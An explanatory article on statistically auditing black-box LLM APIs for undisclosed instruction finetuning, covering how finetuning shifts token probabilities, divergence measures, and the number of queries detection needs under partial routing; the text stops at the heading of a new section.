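# Detecting instruction finetuning in a model presented as the original base model

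## What the audit asks, and what "base model" means in it

Most people who use a large language model do not run it themselves. They send text to a provider's API and get text back, but they cannot see which model wrote it, so they rely on the provider's claim. A model identity audit is an attempt to check that claim using statistics on the text the API returns. In one version of the problem, a provider names a well-known model but serves a copy with some extra training on examples of instructions and answers.

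Suppose a service advertises Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a model of about seven billion parameters whose weights the French company Mistral AI publishes. But the API runs a copy that the provider has trained a little further on 500 pairs of an instruction and a desired answer. The auditor sees only the responses, which remain fluent and to the point. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated this situation on their own machines in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, using 500 examples from the public Alpaca dataset, to find out whether a test could detect the change. The *original model* is the checkpoint, or saved set of weights, that the service claims to run, and the *audited model* is the one that actually answers.

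The difference matters because people learned almost everything they know about a model from one particular set of weights. A benchmark score, a refusal rate or a finding that the model resists some attack describes the original, and further training can change any of these without changing the model's name. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) notes that benchmark suites such as HELM evaluate models through third-party APIs, so an undisclosed modification can affect published scores. If a service changes the model between two experiments, nobody can repeat the first. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 "shadow APIs", resellers that do not document where their answers come from, in the code of 187 academic papers. On three of these services, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 37% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.82%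 on Google's own API. Some harmfulness scores were about 0.23 points below the official figure, and others were nearly twice it. A safety paper that relied on such a service could therefore judge a model safer or more harmful than the official version is.

Those figures cover mismatches of every kind, as do the other field audits. Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) that served Llama models in the summer of 2024. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, flagged 7 of 28 across six platforms. Neither count separates finetuning from other mismatches. The usual motive for a substitution is to save money, which favours a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores its weights at lower precision. A finetuned copy costs about as much to run as the original, so a provider would serve one for other reasons. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025),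 in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mention a provider who reroutes traffic under heavy load to a variant with different finetuning, and Zhu and colleagues mention one who alters the model's behaviour out of malice. These audits don't measure how often either happens.

### Two things called a base model

Mistral-7B-v0.3 is a *pretrained-only model*, meaning it has learned to predict general text but has had no training on instructions. In the demonstration in Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3*, the model receives text that begins "This is a test" and continues it with the wording of an emergency broadcast. Mistral AI made Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 from that checkpoint by *instruction finetuning*, which is further supervised training on pairs of an instruction and a desired answer. In Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3*, "the base model" means the pretrained-only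 one.

On Hugging Face, a site where developers publish model weights, "base model" is used more loosely to mean the checkpoint from which another model was made. The site's documentation, *Model Cards*, describes a base_model field where uploaders name the starting model for their finetune, adapter or quantized version. One of its sample entries is zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model that is itself a finetune. In a thread on the site, *Add base_model*, one participant wanted a separate name, "original_model", and got the reply that base_model would do for finetunes, merges and quantized versions.

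The two senses sometimes refer to the same model. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started their finetuning from LLaMA 7B, which had only been pretrained. In the experiment with the 500 examples, they don't. Zhu and colleagues write that they finetune "two base models", but these are Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which their makers had already tuned on instructions. The experiment therefore measures a second round of instruction tuning.

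That limits how far the result reaches. If a provider claims to serve Mistral-7B-v0.3 and the service politely answers questions, the auditor has a strong hint before doing any statistics. If the claim is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the original answers questions too, and the auditor has to find the difference between two ways of answering. One would expect a first round of tuning to be the easier catch, but the experiment does not test it. Nor do its neighbours. Gao and colleagues finetuned Llama-3 8B Instruct, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, modified five models, every one of them an instruction-tuned version. (The line blurs from the other side as well, since some developers put instruction data into checkpoints that they release as "base".)

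### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The two Mistral models choose from a vocabulary of 32,768 of them. At each step the model computes a score, the logit $z_i$, for every token $i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which the user or the provider sets. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1. Their probabilities are 73% and 27% at $T=1$, and 88% and 12% at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the first token approaches 100%. The service draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

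The *log probability*, or logprob, of a token is the logarithm of its probability, by convention at $T=1$. For a whole response $y$ of $L$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the logprobs simply add up:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A model's *output distribution* assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt at a given sampling setting. It is too large to write out in full, since Mistral's vocabulary allows more than $10^{135}$ sequences of thirty tokens. The auditor gets only a few draws from it. Even an honest service gives different answers to the same prompt, so one odd answer proves nothing. The audit therefore has to be a statistical test rather than a comparison of two texts.

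### What the extra training consists of

In supervised finetuning, a developer runs the model over example texts and adjusts its weights so that the wanted tokens become more probable. Instruction tuning differs from the ordinary kind mainly in its data, as *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* explains: each pair of input and output comes with an instruction, which makes it easier for the model to generalize to new tasks. A record in the Alpaca format has three fields. The documentation of a finetuning tool, LlamaFactory's *Data Preparation*, prints a sample in Chinese, which in English comes to this:

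```
instruction: Calculate the total cost of these items.
input:       Car - 3000 dollars, clothes - 100 dollars, book - 20 dollars.
output:      The car, clothes and book cost 3000 + 100 + 20 = 3120 dollars in all.
```

The Alpaca dataset holds 52,000 such records. Taori and colleagues generated them for under 500 dollars by giving OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a set of 175 human-written pairs as examples, then finetuned LLaMA 7B on them in three hours for under 100 dollars. Five hundred records are about a hundredth of that dataset, so a provider who wants to finetune on that many can afford to. Developers can train the model to predict both the instruction and the output, or only the output. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.datasets._alpaca*, the train_on_input option controls this, and by default the model learns to predict both.

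Zhu and colleagues finetuned the model with *LoRA*, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W+BA$ (up to a scaling factor), where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the rank they used, $r=64$, requires training about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

An instruct model receives the user's message inside a *chat template*, a fixed set of special markers that show where the message starts and stops. Mistral AI's sample code for the Instruct model puts the user's sentence in a message object, which an encoder turns into tokens in the chat format. The sample code for the pretrained-only model passes in a bare string. A chat API applies the template without showing it to the user. This can mislead an auditor, because the same question with and without the template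 is two different prompts, with two different output distributions. A local copy of the original makes a fair comparison only if it gets the same template as the service uses.

### The hypotheses, and two ways to be wrong

The audit starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing is amiss. As Zhu and colleagues formulate it, the audited model and the original have the same output distribution on every prompt, at the same sampling settings. The alternative is that they differ on at least one:

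$$H_0:\ P_{\text{audited}}(\cdot\mid x)=P_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid x)\ \text{ for every prompt } x$$

$$H_1:\ P_{\text{audited}}(\cdot\mid x)\neq P_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid x)\ \text{ for some prompt } x$$

Gao and colleagues named this kind of test the *model equality test*. Their null hypothesis is weaker, requiring equality only over a set of prompts that the auditor chooses. That is closer to practice, since no one can try every prompt, and a finding of no difference applies only to the prompts used. The alternative, $H_1$, is very broad. Quantization, finetuning, a different model, or a hidden system prompt (text that the provider puts ahead of the user's) would each make it true, so rejecting $H_0$ does not show that the model was finetuned.

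The *false-alarm rate*, which statisticians call the type I error rate, is the probability that a test flags an unmodified model. Zhu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both limit it to 5%. That may be tolerable for a single audit, but an auditor who ran such a test every hour at that rate would average more than one false alarm a day against a service that never changed.

A test's *power* is the probability that it catches a model that has been modified. At a power of 0.8, it catches the modified model in four audits out of five. Neither power nor the false alarm rate means much alone. *API-TAIL* (2026), a company's paper on auditing from text, points out that a test can easily keep its false alarms low by flagging nothing, but such a test has no power. Power also depends on how the model was changed and how many queries the audit can use. It falls when the provider sends only some requests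 to the modified copy. The share sent there is called the *routing fraction*. At a routing fraction of 0.1, nine answers in ten come from the genuine original.

### What the auditor has in hand

An auditor can get at least the text of a service's responses. Some services also return logprobs for the few most likely tokens at each step. When Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to 710 reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 of them (23%) returned logprobs, between 5 and 20 per token. Providers may withdraw such extras. According to Cai and colleagues, several large providers removed or restricted a setting for biasing the logits after researchers showed that outsiders could use it to reconstruct the full logits. If the audited model is a download, such as a checkpoint that its uploader describes as an unmodified copy, the auditor has the weights and can compute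 every logprob. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls access to text alone black-box, access to logprobs grey-box and access to weights white-box.

Besides access to the audited model, the auditor needs a *reference*, something trustworthy to compare it with. The best reference is a copy of the original model on the auditor's own machine. The auditor can generate as many responses from it as they need. They can also feed it the text that the service returned and read off the probability the original gives to each token. An auditor with text-only access to the audited model therefore still has probabilities to work with, though they are the original's and not the audited model's. *API-TAIL* relies on these probabilities. An auditor who has the weights of both models can also subtract one set from the other, which shows immediately whether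 anything differs, but not why.

A trusted copy exists only where the developer has published the weights. For closed models, the auditor can instead compare current outputs with earlier ones from the same service, an option that Gao and colleagues include in their framework. This can reveal only changes made after the auditor collected the earlier outputs, so a provider who served the finetuned copy from the first day will pass every later comparison. Cai and colleagues also consider proof that the provider supplies, such as an attestation from secure hardware, but that needs the provider's cooperation.

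In all of these situations, the auditor doesn't have the 500 training records or know their subject, which might be sums, recipes or tax advice. So the auditor cannot enter a training instruction to see whether the model gives the memorised answer, choose prompts from the right field, or train a second copy on the same data to learn what the change would look like. The prompts have to come from a neutral source. Zhu and colleagues take theirs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. The audit can succeed only if training on one subject also changes the model's probabilities on prompts about other subjects.

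## How instruction finetuning changes a model's output distribution

How training changes the probabilities of individual tokens determines whether training on one subject affects a model's answers about another. A little calculus is enough to work out these changes.

### One training step

During instruction finetuning, a program feeds the model an instruction and the start of its answer, and looks up the probability that the model gives to the answer's next token. The *loss* is a number that measures how far the model falls short of giving those tokens probability 1. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the conventional version as the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens. For instructions $x_n$ with answers $y_n$ of $L_n$ tokens, it is

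$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{\sum_n\sum_{t=1}^{L_n}\log P(y_{n,t}\mid x_n,\,y_{n,1},\dots,y_{n,t-1})}{\sum_n L_n}$$

The model reads the instruction's tokens, but they add nothing to the sum. (If the developer trains on the instruction as well, its tokens get terms of their own.)

Now take a single position, where the answer's next token is $k$. Putting the softmax formula into $-\log P_k$, at temperature 1, gives

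$$-\log P_k=-z_k+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and the derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log P_k)}{\partial z_i}=P_i-d_i$$

where $d_i$ is 1 for the target token $k$ and 0 for every other token. The gradient on the logits is simply the predicted probabilities minus the target. Training moves each logit the opposite way, so the target's logit rises by an amount proportional to $1-P_k$, and every other logit falls in proportion to its own token's probability.

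Suppose there are three possible tokens, and the answer in the training data continues with the least likely of them. One step of size 1 on the logits does this:

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.29 |
| C (target) | 0.05 | +0.95 | 0.19 |

The target's probability almost quadruples. B's probability also rises slightly, even though its logit fell, because A's logit fell further. If the target had started at 0.99 instead, its logit would have risen by only 0.01. Training therefore changes the logits most at tokens the original model was unlikely to write.

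The same context can appear in many records with different continuations. For example, every answer starts right after the chat template's last marker, but some begin with "The" and others with "Here". The average gradient is still $P_i-d_i$, but $d_i$ is now the share of cases in which token $i$ came next. The gradient reaches zero when the model's probabilities match those shares, so finetuning pulls the model's output distribution towards that of the source of the answers, which for Alpaca was text-davinci-003.

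### Measuring the shift

Let $P$ be the original model's distribution over the next token and $Q$ the finetuned model's. *Total variation* is the share of the probability that has moved:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|P_i-Q_i|$$

In the table, A lost 18 percentage points, of which 14 went to C and 4 to B, so the total variation is 0.18. Total variation is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no tokens.

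*Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL, is an average log ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

Each token the finetuned model generates has a log probability under that model and another under the original. KL is the average of the first minus the second. In the example it is 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits each). KL is not symmetric, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.11 nats.

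The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses is the sum of the average divergences at each token position. A shift of 0.01 nats per token would be very hard to notice at any one token, but it adds up to 2 nats over a 200-token response.

One drawback is that KL becomes infinite if the original gives zero probability to a token that the finetuned model sometimes writes. This can easily happen when a service cuts off unlikely tokens before it samples. *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, or JS, avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them:

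$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

JS is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. In the example it is 0.03 nats. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) uses JS to compare models token by token because it is symmetric and bounded.

### Why prompts on other subjects shift too

The step in the table changed only three logits at one position. A real optimizer can't do that, because it changes the weights, and the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

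Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that records how much each logit after the text $x$ changes when each weight changes slightly. A small step of plain gradient descent on $x$, with learning rate $\eta$, then changes the logits after some other text $x'$ by approximately

$$\Delta z(x')\approx-\eta\,J(x')\,J(x)^{\top}(P-d)$$

The last factor is the gradient from before. The product of the two matrices measures how much the logits after the two texts depend on the same weights. It should be smaller for a recipe and a question about tax than for two recipes. It would be zero only if the logits after the two texts depended on the weights in completely unrelated ways, which is unlikely when both texts contain the same chat markers and many of the same common words. LoRA doesn't prevent the change from spreading to other prompts, because the model also uses the added matrix $BA$ to process every prompt.

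The formula shows that outputs on other prompts should shift, but not by how much. Chatterjee and colleagues finetuned pretrained-only models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 150,000 records with the loss above, and compared the average log probability per token before and after. The log probabilities of the instructions fell, even though instruction tokens were never training targets. These instructions came from the training collection, so the result doesn't show how far the effect extends beyond it.

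*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared the log probabilities that 66 finetuned models and their parent models gave to 10,000 passages unrelated to the finetuning. The passages came from the Pile, a public collection of general text. The paper estimated the KL divergence between each finetuned model and its parent from how much the difference in log probability varied across passages. The median was 0.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.95 for two random models of the same type, such as two Llama-3 models, and 2.2 for two random models of any type.

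Finetuning usually causes a clear shift on unrelated text, though one much smaller than the difference between two model families. But storing a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 shifted it by 0.44 bits per byte, slightly more than the typical finetune did, so an auditor could not tell these two causes apart from the size of the shift alone. The 66 pairs are also mixed, because Kishino and colleagues took the family relationships from Hugging Face, where the parent may be a pretrained-only model or a chat model.

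### Where in a response the shift falls

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues made an early attempt to locate the shift. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 instructions, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the same preceding text to the pretrained-only Llama-2-7B and checked where it ranked the chat model's chosen token. They called a position *unshifted* if the pretrained-only model also ranked that token first, *marginal* if it ranked the token second or third, and *shifted* if it ranked the token lower.

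About 78% of positions were unshifted, and 92% were unshifted or marginal. Lin and colleagues also examined two pairs whose tuned models, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, were tuned only by supervised training, and found that 5 to 7% of positions were shifted in all three pairs. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Here", "Thank", and the "Remember" that introduces closing advice. Tokens stating facts, such as the name and weight of a dog breed, were mostly unshifted. The differences were largest at the start of a response and shrank as it went on.

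Part of that decline comes from the method. Both models condition on the text the chat model has generated so far, and once a response has begun "Thank you for asking! The", a pretrained-only model will also continue like an assistant. An auditor who scores a service's responses under the original model will see the same effect.

Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning affects only a very small fraction of tokens. This fairly describes changes in the most likely token, but it understates the change in the distribution. In the worked example, A is the most likely token both before and after the step, so their method would count the position as unshifted even though 18% of the probability has moved. A test that uses probabilities, or many samples at temperature 1, can detect such a change.

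Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated the rank analysis on newer models in *The Imitation Game*. They started from Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which they call base models although all three had already been instruction-tuned. They trained the models either on about 114,000 written solutions to reasoning problems or by reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable.

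| Study | Starting model | Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Pretrained-only | Supervised, then from human preferences | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Zhang, Liao and colleagues | Already tuned | Supervised | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Zhang, Liao and colleagues | Already tuned | Reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After supervised training, the shifted tokens included "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid", words from the training problems and their instructions. Zhang, Liao and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had picked up the surface style of its training data. An auditor may therefore get a hint of what the data was about from the words that shift.

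*Sparse but Critical* found the same contrast using a finer measure, the JS divergence at each token. The Qwen team started from Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained-only model, and measured how far its tuned versions diverged from it in their answers to competition mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, more than 83% of positions showed almost no divergence under one training recipe, and more than 98% under a stricter one. Supervised finetuning on 42,000 worked solutions produced many more divergent positions. These occurred throughout the response, with a peak near the start, and more often where the original model had divided its probability among several tokens. Supervised finetuning also changed the weights two to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did when the amounts of data and training were equal.

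The team computed these divergences after cutting each distribution down to its most likely tokens, those that make up 70% of the probability. If both models give the same token more than 70%, only that token remains and the divergence is exactly zero, however much the models differ on the other tokens. The team repeated the measurement on the full distributions and saw the same pattern, so the contrast with supervised finetuning doesn't depend on the cut. But "near zero" here means small enough to leave the sampled text almost unaffected, and the log probabilities may still have changed.

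One result seems to contradict this. When Chatterjee and colleagues measured the answers instead of the instructions, they found that the average log probability per token had hardly changed, except in Mistral-7B, even though the training is supposed to raise it. This is probably because they averaged over whole responses. If a few opening and linking words become much more probable and the other 90% of tokens were already likely, the average changes very little. An auditor who reduces each response to one average could therefore lose much of the signal.

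### How tuning narrows the choice

Besides moving probability from one token to another, tuning usually concentrates it on fewer of them. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the *branching factor*, the effective number of tokens that a model chooses between at each step. For a response of $N$ tokens it is

$$B=\exp\!\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over responses. A model that always chose evenly between four tokens would have a branching factor of 4, and one that always wrote the same response would have a branching factor of 1.

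Yang and colleagues compared pretrained-only and tuned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing. The tuned models' branching factors were usually two to five times lower. The difference could be much larger at the start of a response, where in one case the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2. The tuned models had also been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the drop can't all be attributed to instruction finetuning. When a pretrained-only model was given a few opening words in the style of an assistant, such as "Sure", its branching factor also fell quickly. They take this to mean that the pretrained-only model could already produce these low-branching continuations, and that tuning mainly steers the model toward them.

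Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured the same narrowing by asking models to pick a random integer between 1 and $N$, a question with no right answer. Earlier studies had asked models many times and counted the replies. Ansari instead computed each integer's probability directly from the token probabilities, so the results have no sampling error. The calculation includes the probability that the model stops after the integer, because a model that writes "1" may continue to "17". With $N=30$, Ansari calculated the total variation distance between each model's distribution and a uniform one, for 15 pairs of a pretrained-only checkpoint and its instruct version.

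The instruct version was further from uniform than the base version in all 15 pairs. The distance from uniform rose from 0.063 to 0.520 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.135 to 0.966 for Gemma-3-4b. The latter is about the maximum for a distribution over 30 integers, as the instruct version gave 17 a probability that rounds to 1.000. The smallest change was in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260. Cutting off the least likely 5% of tokens before sampling added a median of only 0.035, so nearly all of the concentration comes from the model rather than the sampler.

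These figures also give a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two versions of each model. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at least the difference between the two versions' distances from uniform. The bound is 0.83 for Gemma-3-4b, on a one-sentence prompt, but only 0.115 for SmolLM2-1.7B, though the true distance may be larger.

Some of the difference could come from the prompt format. The pretrained-only models were given the question as a text to complete, after two worked examples, while the instruct models were given it in their chat template with "Answer:" already filled in. Some could also come from other training, because the instruct versions are the developers' finished products and have often had more than instruction finetuning. The 15 pairs exclude Mistral-7B because its Instruct version almost never stopped after a bare number with this prompt.

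The direction of the change is hard to predict, too. The pretrained-only Qwen3-1.7B was most likely to output 17, while its tuned version outputs 15 with probability 0.993. An auditor who expected tuned models to output one particular number would often be wrong. Few instruction datasets are likely to contain many requests for a random number up to 30, so most of this change probably came from training on other prompts.

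The gradient explains part of the narrowing. Training pulls $P$ towards the distribution of the answers in the data, which is narrow if one model wrote them all in one style. But not every step narrows the choice. In the worked example, the effective number of tokens rose from 2.1 to 2.8 because the step moved probability from the most likely token to an unlikely one. After three more steps towards the same target, C has 76% of the probability and the effective number is down to 2.0.

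### A first round of tuning and a second

Most of these large effects come from the first round of tuning, which turns a pretrained-only model into an assistant. In the running example, the original model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, has already had this tuning. When asked for the total cost of a car, some clothes and a book, it already replies with a short calculation. Its probabilities are therefore already close to the shares in the training data in most contexts, and $P-d$ is small. The remaining differences are in style, such as the length of an answer or whether it opens by restating the question.

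Narrowing is a poor guide here because the instruct model's output distribution is already narrow. If the new answers differ in style from the model's own, early training may widen the distribution for a while, as in the worked example. Testing for unusually uniform responses would work much better for checking a claim that a served model is pretrained only.

A second round of finetuning can shift many tokens if it is long enough. In the rank analysis by Zhang, Liao and colleagues, supervised training of already tuned models left 78.9% of positions unshifted, almost the same share as Lin and colleagues found after a first round. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the match may be a coincidence.

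The finetuning in the running example is short. Chatterjee and colleagues updated the weights after every 64 records, or about 2,300 times for their 150,000 records. At the same rate, one pass through 500 records takes eight updates, though a provider could use smaller batches or several passes. None of these studies measured token shifts after so little training, and their results are no reason to expect a shift anywhere near as large. It would take an experiment to find out whether the shift is large enough to detect on unrelated prompts.

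### Training a model on its own answers

Instruction finetuning should leave almost no trace if the original model wrote the training answers. Suppose the provider collects 500 instructions, has the original model answer them at temperature 1, and finetunes the model on those answers. The records look like any other instruction data, but because the model wrote the answers itself, token $i$ comes next with probability $P_i$. The expected value of $d_i$ is then $P_i$, and the expected gradient is $P_i-P_i=0$.

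The three tokens from before show how this works. The model's own samples continue with A 70% of the time, and each time the gradient on A's logit is $0.70-1=-0.30$. The other 30% of the time it is $+0.70$. The average is $0.7\times(-0.30)+0.3\times0.70=0$, and the same happens for B and C. It also holds for the weights. For any prompt $x$,

$$\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log P(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y P(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

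because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

The result holds only on average, so real training would still change the model somewhat. In 500 answers, some tokens will by chance appear more often than their probabilities predict, and the model learns to favor them. Several passes over the same records would teach it to repeat particular answers. If the loss also covers the instructions, their gradient doesn't average to zero, because people wrote them. Common optimizers also rescale the gradient, so even noise can produce fairly large steps. Still, none of these effects pushes the model steadily in one direction, as training on another author's style would.

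The cancellation also depends on the provider keeping every answer and sampling at temperature 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the three tokens would have probabilities of 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005, and training on those samples would push A up and the other two down. Keeping only the answers that pass some check has a similar effect, as does reinforcement learning with a checking program, because both favour some of the model's samples over others. If every answer earned the same reward in reinforcement learning, the average gradient would be zero, so only differences in reward change the model. This fits the sparse shifts that the Qwen team measured, though they did not test this explanation.

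If the self-trained model's output distribution has stayed the same, the null hypothesis is true, and a test that reports no difference is correct. The provider's statement that the model is unmodified would still be false. An auditor with both sets of weights could show this, but no number of prompts would be enough without them.

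## How many queries a shift of a given size requires

If finetuning has changed the audited model's answers to some prompt, an auditor who keeps sending that prompt will eventually notice. The number of queries this takes depends on the size of the shift and on what the auditor knows about it in advance. It is lowest when the auditor knows the exact output distributions of both the base model and the audited model. No auditor does, but this case gives a minimum to compare every real test against.

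### The best test when both distributions are known

Let $P$ be the original model's distribution over responses and $Q$ the finetuned model's. For each response $y_i$ to a prompt $x_i$, the auditor takes the log of the ratio of its two probabilities and adds it to a running total:

$$\Lambda_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{Q(y_i\mid x_i)}{P(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

The auditor flags the service if the total exceeds a threshold, which sets the false-alarm rate. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with the same false-alarm rate has more power.

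For example, if a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", the original model $P$ might answer "yes" with probability 0.60 and the finetuned model $Q$ with probability 0.70. Each "yes" then adds $\log(0.7/0.6)=0.154$ to the total log-likelihood ratio, and each "no" subtracts 0.288. If the finetuned model is answering, the total rises by an average of $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=0.0216$ nats per answer. If the original is answering, it falls by an average of $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.0226$ nats. The KL divergence is therefore the average evidence each answer provides.

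A single answer moves the total up or down by about ten times the average change per answer, so the trend takes many answers to show. But the trend grows in proportion to the number of answers, $n$, while the noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$. After 181 answers, the total averages about $+3.9$ for the finetuned model and $-4.1$ for the original, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 in both cases.

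From there, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of answers. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that, for two hypotheses that are equally likely beforehand, the number of samples needed to bring the error down to $\delta$ is proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/h^2$. Here $h^2=1-\sum_y\sqrt{P(y)Q(y)}$ is the Hellinger divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. In the example, $h^2$ is 0.0055, so each tenfold cut in the error takes roughly 420 more answers.

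Longer responses carry more evidence. A response with a total divergence of 2 nats provides about as much evidence as 93 of these yes-or-no answers. But to collect that evidence, the auditor must be able to compute $Q$.

### Sample sizes, and the effect of routing

In practice the auditor wouldn't know whether "yes" had become more or less likely, so the test has to be two-sided. If $p_0$ is the original's probability of "yes" and $p_1$ the audited model's, the number of answers needed is about

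$$n=\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$ and $z_\beta=0.84$. Detecting a shift from $p_0=0.60$ to $p_1=0.70$ then requires 181 answers. An auditor who knew the shift could only be upwards would need 142.

Both figures are for an auditor who knows the 0.60 exactly. An auditor with a copy of the original can read it from the token probabilities. One who also has to estimate it from samples needs more answers, about 356 from each model.

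Now suppose only a tenth of requests reach the finetuned model. The service then answers "yes" with probability $0.9\times0.60+0.1\times0.70=0.61$, so the gap to detect is 0.01.

| Routing fraction | Probability of "yes" | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 181 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 742 |
| 20% | 0.62 | 4,680 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 18,800 |
| 1% | 0.601 | 1.9 million |

A gap one tenth the size needs about a hundred times as many answers. This inverse-square rule comes from the divergence, which for a small gap $\Delta$ is approximately $\Delta^2/(2p_0(1-p_0))$. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, give the general form. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of requests goes to a model with distribution $R$, the number of queries grows as

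$$n\approx\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\epsilon^2\,\chi^2(R\,\|\,P)},\qquad \chi^2(R\,\|\,P)=\sum_y\frac{(R(y)-P(y))^2}{P(y)}$$

with $z_{\alpha/2}$ in place of $z_\alpha$ for a two-sided test. In the example $\chi^2$ is 0.0417, which gives about 18,800 again at $\epsilon=0.1$.

The rule is much less severe when the second model gives answers that the original almost never gives. Zhang and colleagues call such an answer a *tell*. Suppose that half of the finetuned model's responses are tells. At a routing fraction of 10%, one in twenty of the service's responses is a tell, and 33 queries have a more than 80% chance of producing at least one. Halving the routing fraction only doubles the number of queries needed. However, to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% over 33 queries, the original must produce a tell less than about 0.15% of the time.

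Zhang and colleagues found this gentler scaling among commercial models. They asked 17 models for random strings and mixed the answers of one model into those of another. To tell a mixed batch from an unmixed one reliably, the median pair needed about 64 queries when 5% of the answers came from the second model, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. Closely related models were among the hard pairs, though, and when the second "model" was the original at a different temperature, the number of queries needed followed the inverse-square rule. A copy given extra training on 500 records is more similar to its original than any of the 17 models are to one another. It may have a distinguishing feature, such as an opening phrase that the original never uses, but an auditor should plan for the number of queries that the inverse-square rule requires.

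In *API-TAIL*, power dropped quickly as a related model answered a smaller share of requests. With 200 requests for responses of up to 30 tokens, the test detected an older release of the claimed Qwen model with a power of 0.73 when that release answered 25% of requests, 0.33 at 10% and 0.09 at 5%. Doubling the requests to 400 raised the power at 10% to 0.62. A DeepSeek model was much easier to detect, with a power of 0.76 even at 5%, but neither substitute was a finetuned copy of the claimed model.

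All of this assumes that the provider routes requests at random. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could lower the fraction when queries look like an audit, for example because the same prompt keeps arriving. The auditor's 18,800 answers would then reflect a lower fraction than ordinary users get.

An auditor can save queries by checking the total after each answer and stopping once it crosses a threshold. With the likelihood ratio from the first example and the same error rates, this sequential test stops after an average of about 88 answers if the finetuned model is responding and 59 if the original is, compared with 142 for the fixed-size test. The thresholds have to allow for the repeated checks, because running an ordinary 5% test after every answer and stopping at the first significant result would give a false-alarm rate far above 5%.

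### What the missing training data costs

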